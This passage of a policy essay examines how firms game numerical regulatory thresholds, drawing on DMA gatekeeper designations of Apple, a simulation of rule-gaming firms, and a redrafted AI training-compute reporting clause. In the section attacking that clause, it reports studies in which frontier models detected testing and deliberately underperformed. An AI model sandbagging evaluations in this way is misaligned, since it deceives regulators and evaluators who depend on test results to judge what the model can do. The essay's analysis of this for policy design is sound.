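In its decision of September 5, 2023, the European Commission answered that every version of Safari has the same main functions and the same purpose of letting people reach and use web pages. Users could also synchronize their bookmarks and passwords between devices, and the Commission quoted Apple's website, "Same Safari. Different device". Apple had acknowledged that Safari on the iPhone met the thresholds by itself, so the argument could not have kept the company out of the category and would at most have freed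 the iPad and Mac versions from the duties.

Apple didn't take the Safari point to court. The EU General Court's *Judgment of the General Court* (2026) lists Apple's challenges over its App Store, its iPhone operating system (iOS) and its messaging service, iMessage. Apple argued that it ran five separate App Stores. The court rejected that argument on July 8, 2026, holding that the stores all connect app developers with users, according to Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026). The Commission had given much the same reason for Safari. Apple could still appeal on points of law.

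None of this tested Article 13, because Apple was describing products that already existed and the Commission relied on the definition of a web browser. The episode is better evidence for defining the unit by its purpose than for anti-circumvention clauses. Defining by purpose still leaves room for argument, since the Commission treated the iPhone's and the iPad's operating systems as two services, although both run apps on a touchscreen.

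The words "in order to" could be the weak point of Article 13 of the Digital Markets Act. A company can usually find a business reason for a new structure, as Uber did for its app changes, and regulators then have to argue about motive. A clause covering any split that had the *effect* of keeping a company under a threshold would avoid that problem, but it would also catch companies that sold a division for ordinary reasons. The title of Franck and Peitz (2023), *The Digital Markets Act and the Whack-A-Mole Challenge*, captures the worry about enforcing the rules one scheme at a time.

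Aggregation clauses count related things together automatically, regardless of motive. SB 53 combines the revenue of companies under common control, and the new American chip rule counts networked data centers together. Officials can check both common control and networking. But unrelated firms can still divide the work, and a firm knows exactly how much ownership or networking to avoid.

### Designation

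Under the Digital Markets Act, the European Commission can designate a company as a gatekeeper even if it falls below the numerical thresholds, as long as it has the position they are meant to detect. The Commission weighs factors such as network effects and how hard it is for users to switch. It investigated Apple's iPad operating system, which fell below the thresholds, and designated it on April 29, 2024, almost eight months after its first decision on Apple.

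The European Commission can also leave out a service that meets the thresholds. Apple admitted that iMessage met them but argued that it was not an important gateway for businesses. After an investigation, the Commission decided in February 2024 not to designate it. In 2025 the Commission removed a service from a designation for the first time, because the service no longer met the thresholds. It also began examining whether to designate the cloud services of Amazon and Microsoft on qualitative grounds. At the end of that year, the Commission counted seven gatekeepers with 23 services.

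The American government suddenly required a license for Nvidia's H20, then reversed the decision four months later. By contrast, the European procedure has set criteria and time limits and lets companies submit arguments, which makes the process slower but the outcome easier to predict.

Designation also depends on who governs. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a designated tier for AI labs whose failure would have wide consequences, modeled on the treatment of very large banks. Mehta notes that American regulators tightened the equivalent rules for financial firms in 2023 and proposed to partly reverse them in 2026.

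Mehta also recommends basing requirements on a lab's record over a recent period, so that the lab gains little by dipping below a threshold at the right moment. A firm can still gain from such a dip under the Digital Markets Act's three-year test, because a service must meet the threshold in *each* year. A service with 60 million users, then 44 million, then 60 million averages about 55 million but would not trigger the presumption. The Commission would then have to fall back on designation.

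### He's simulation of clear rules and updates

Nvidia's responses suggest that when regulators change a numerical threshold, firms cluster at the new one. Researchers can't easily tell how general this is, because they rarely see the same firms under different kinds of rules. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) uses an artificial market to compare different kinds of rules.

In the simulation, 80 firms repeatedly choose among seven strategies, which range from doing more than the law requires to openly breaking it. They learn from their profits and copy successful rivals. The law sets a limit on risk that starts at 0.58, and *clustering* is the share of firms whose risk is within 0.045 below the limit. The simulation also calculates an index of harm to consumers. It ran 30 times for each kind of rule.

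| Rule | Share of firms just under the limit | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Vague and fixed | 0.367 | 0.175 |
| Clear and fixed | 0.411 | 0.202 |
| Clear, with routine updates | 0.409 | 0.194 |
| Clear, with updates, a check on outcomes and partly random audits | 0.380 | 0.177 |

Replacing a vague rule with a clear one raised the number of firms at the edge from about 29 to 33. Routine updates, which changed the limit and the audit rate when harm or clustering rose, reduced harm slightly, but the 0.002 change in clustering was too small to distinguish from chance. The last design lowered clustering by 0.032 with the same expected number of audits.

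He then removed the parts of that design one at a time in a smaller set of runs. Without the check on outcomes, which prompts a review when a firm seems to be causing harm, the harm index rose from 0.177 to 0.197. Without the random element, it rose to only 0.179.

All of these firms are synthetic. The researcher chose the cost and harm of each strategy instead of estimating them from a real industry, and assumed that firms copy each other more readily when rules are clear. Clustering reached 0.413 with all the assumed effects of clarity, and 0.376 when only the regulator's measurements became more precise. Much of the result therefore follows from the assumptions. The last design's advantage over a fixed clear rule also disappeared under a wider definition of "just under the limit".

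The vague rule also caused about as little harm as the best clear one. The simulation may understate the harm of vague rules, because it leaves out courts, lobbyists and lawsuits, where vagueness does most of its damage. It shows that frequent updates need not reduce gaming and gives a reason to try outcome checks, but a legislature can't use it to estimate how large either effect would be.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) adds that lawmakers should be able to replace the metric as well as change the threshold. BIS replaced its metric in its 2023 chip rule, and Nvidia designed its next chips for China around the new one.

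### Who pays for stricter wording

The firms that a broad law targets are often the first to speak for the people it might harm unintentionally, as Pace-O-Matic did for small businesses and Uber did for its drivers. These groups make better witnesses than the firms, and some of their complaints are true, such as those of California's freelance writers, who did lose work.

Legal uncertainty hurts small firms more than large ones. A company like Apple can pay lawyers to argue for three years over whether it has one App Store or five. A startup may avoid any product near the line, including ones lawmakers wanted to allow. Kaplow's comparison of rules and standards predicts this.

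Criminal penalties limit how broadly drafters can word a rule. American courts resolve serious doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor, and they strike down offenses so vague that ordinary people can't tell what the law forbids. Pennsylvania's Commonwealth Court cited the criminal nature of the gambling ban when it refused to borrow the wider definition. The Platform Work Directive avoids the problem by leaving criminal cases out of its presumption. Drafters can also use a broad definition for the duty and a narrow one for the crime, for instance by punishing only a firm that ignores an official decision naming its product. A similar recommendation for outcome checks is that they should lead to a review or a shift in the burden of proof instead of automatic liability, and that firms should get notice, reasons and a right to challenge.

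Many of the exemptions come from lobbying, which organized groups do better than scattered ones. Uber and its allies wrote their own exemption through Proposition 22. An exemption also brings back the problem that the strict rule solved, because firms can design products around its conditions.

### Redrafting an AI compute clause

The same tools can improve a simple clause about AI training. The starting point is an invented one, and every number in the examples is invented too:

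> A developer that releases an AI model must file a safety report if the model's main training run used more than 10^26 operations.

A developer can escape it by splitting the training into stages, keeping the model in-house or training a small model from a large one. The redraft replaces it with six provisions:

1. To make the stage, the method and the release irrelevant, and to cover everyone: "Any person doing business in the state who trains an AI model must file a safety report if the training used more than 10^26 operations in total, at any stage and by any method, whether or not that person releases the model."
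2. To add related work together: "The total includes operations that the same person, or anyone under common control with that person, used to train any model whose weights or outputs went into this one."
3. To turn the line into a presumption with two conditions: "No report is due if the person proves that the model performs far below the leading models on the agency's tests, and that it would still do so after modest further training."
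4. To judge substance: "The agency shall test what the model can do with the tools and computing time that users can obtain, whatever purpose the person states."
5. To stop unrelated firms from dividing the job: "If persons agree to divide the training of a model between them, the agency may add their operations together."
6. To allow designation and updating: "The agency may name a model below the line that performs about as well as the leading models, after giving notice, reasons and a chance to reply. Each year it shall review the line, and whether operations are still the right measure."

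Six test cases give a rough idea of what each provision adds.

| Model | Original clause | New clause |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10^25 operations of pretraining and 3 × 10^25 of later training | Outside | Inside, under provision 1 |
| 2 × 10^26 operations, for use only inside the company | Outside | Inside, under provision 1 |
| A student model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations on that company's private model's answers | Outside | Inside, under provision 2 |
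| A spelling checker trained with 10^21 operations on the same answers | Outside | Inside under provision 2, then out again if the company proves both conditions |
| 9 × 10^25 operations by one firm and, by agreement, 3 × 10^25 by another | Outside | Inside if the agency applies provision 5 |
| 2 × 10^25 operations, but a match for the leaders when it reasons for longer | Outside | Inside only if the agency names it under provision 6 |

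Provision 2 counts the teacher model's actual training instead of using the multiplier that Pistillo and Villalobos propose, so it doesn't cover a university that uses a public model as the teacher. It works only when the same group trained both the teacher and the student.

### Attacking the new clause

A company could buy its training text from an independent lab. The two firms are not under common control, so provision 2 doesn't apply. The agency could treat the purchase as an agreement to divide the training, but then every startup that pays for a large model's answers and trains on them might have to add that model's 2 × 10^26 operations to its own total. If the agency doesn't treat it that way, a large company can use an outside lab's model as the teacher and stay under the threshold. A better definition of "divide" would help, perhaps one based on whether the lab made the text to order,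 although many honest data suppliers also make text to order.

The spelling checker example also raises a second problem, which is workload. A lab that makes 200 small models a year from one large model would have to prove its case 200 times. At 40 hours each, that is 8,000 hours, or more than four people working full time, and the agency would have to read the results too. Lawmakers could exempt any model whose own training used less than 10^23 operations, but that would create a new threshold, and developers would learn how good a student model they could make just below it.

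Provision 3 works only if test results show what a model can do. A developer could train a model to do badly on the tests, and some models can do so without such training. Mehta cites studies in which frontier models detected that they were being tested and deliberately underperformed. His proposal also weights testers' hours by their access, with placeholder values of 1.0 for full access to the model's internals and 0.2 for ordinary use from outside. Provision 3 should therefore require full access, which developers will resist because it exposes their most valuable property.

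Provision 4 could change a model's category even if nobody modifies the model. If computing gets cheaper, users can afford longer reasoning, and a model that was far behind in January may do much better in December. Changing the category is right if the aim is to track danger, but it means the developer could become subject to a duty at any time after launch, even after the team that built the model has moved on.

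The power to designate individual models would probably be too slow to use often. The Commission took almost eight months to designate the iPad's operating system, which changes little from year to year, and an AI developer could release a successor model in that time. An agency that rushed would give weaker reasons and lose more appeals. Under a new government, an agency might stop designating models altogether, or raise the threshold at its annual review until few models met it.

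The new clause is too vague for criminal penalties because it uses phrases such as "far below", "modest further training" and "about as well as". The original clause could support a serious penalty because a developer can count operations. Under the new one, lawmakers would need to limit heavy fines to developers that hide records or ignore a decision addressed to them, which lowers the expected penalty for a company willing to wait for a decision before complying.

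The clause also leaves a gap in who must report. A foreign developer with no business in the state could license its model to an unrelated reseller there. The developer would fall outside provision 1, and the reseller wouldn't have trained the model, so nobody would file a report. The EU's guidelines address a version of this problem by treating the firm that brings the model into Europe as its provider. If the state copied that approach, the reseller would have to write a safety report about a model whose training it never saw.

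California's vetoed SB 1047 defined a "covered model derivative" to include unmodified copies of a covered model, copies with limited fine-tuning and copies combined with other software. Adding this category to an AI law would make clear that a customer's lightly changed copy is not a new model. But it would also leave the original developer responsible for versions it can't inspect, especially once it has published the weights.
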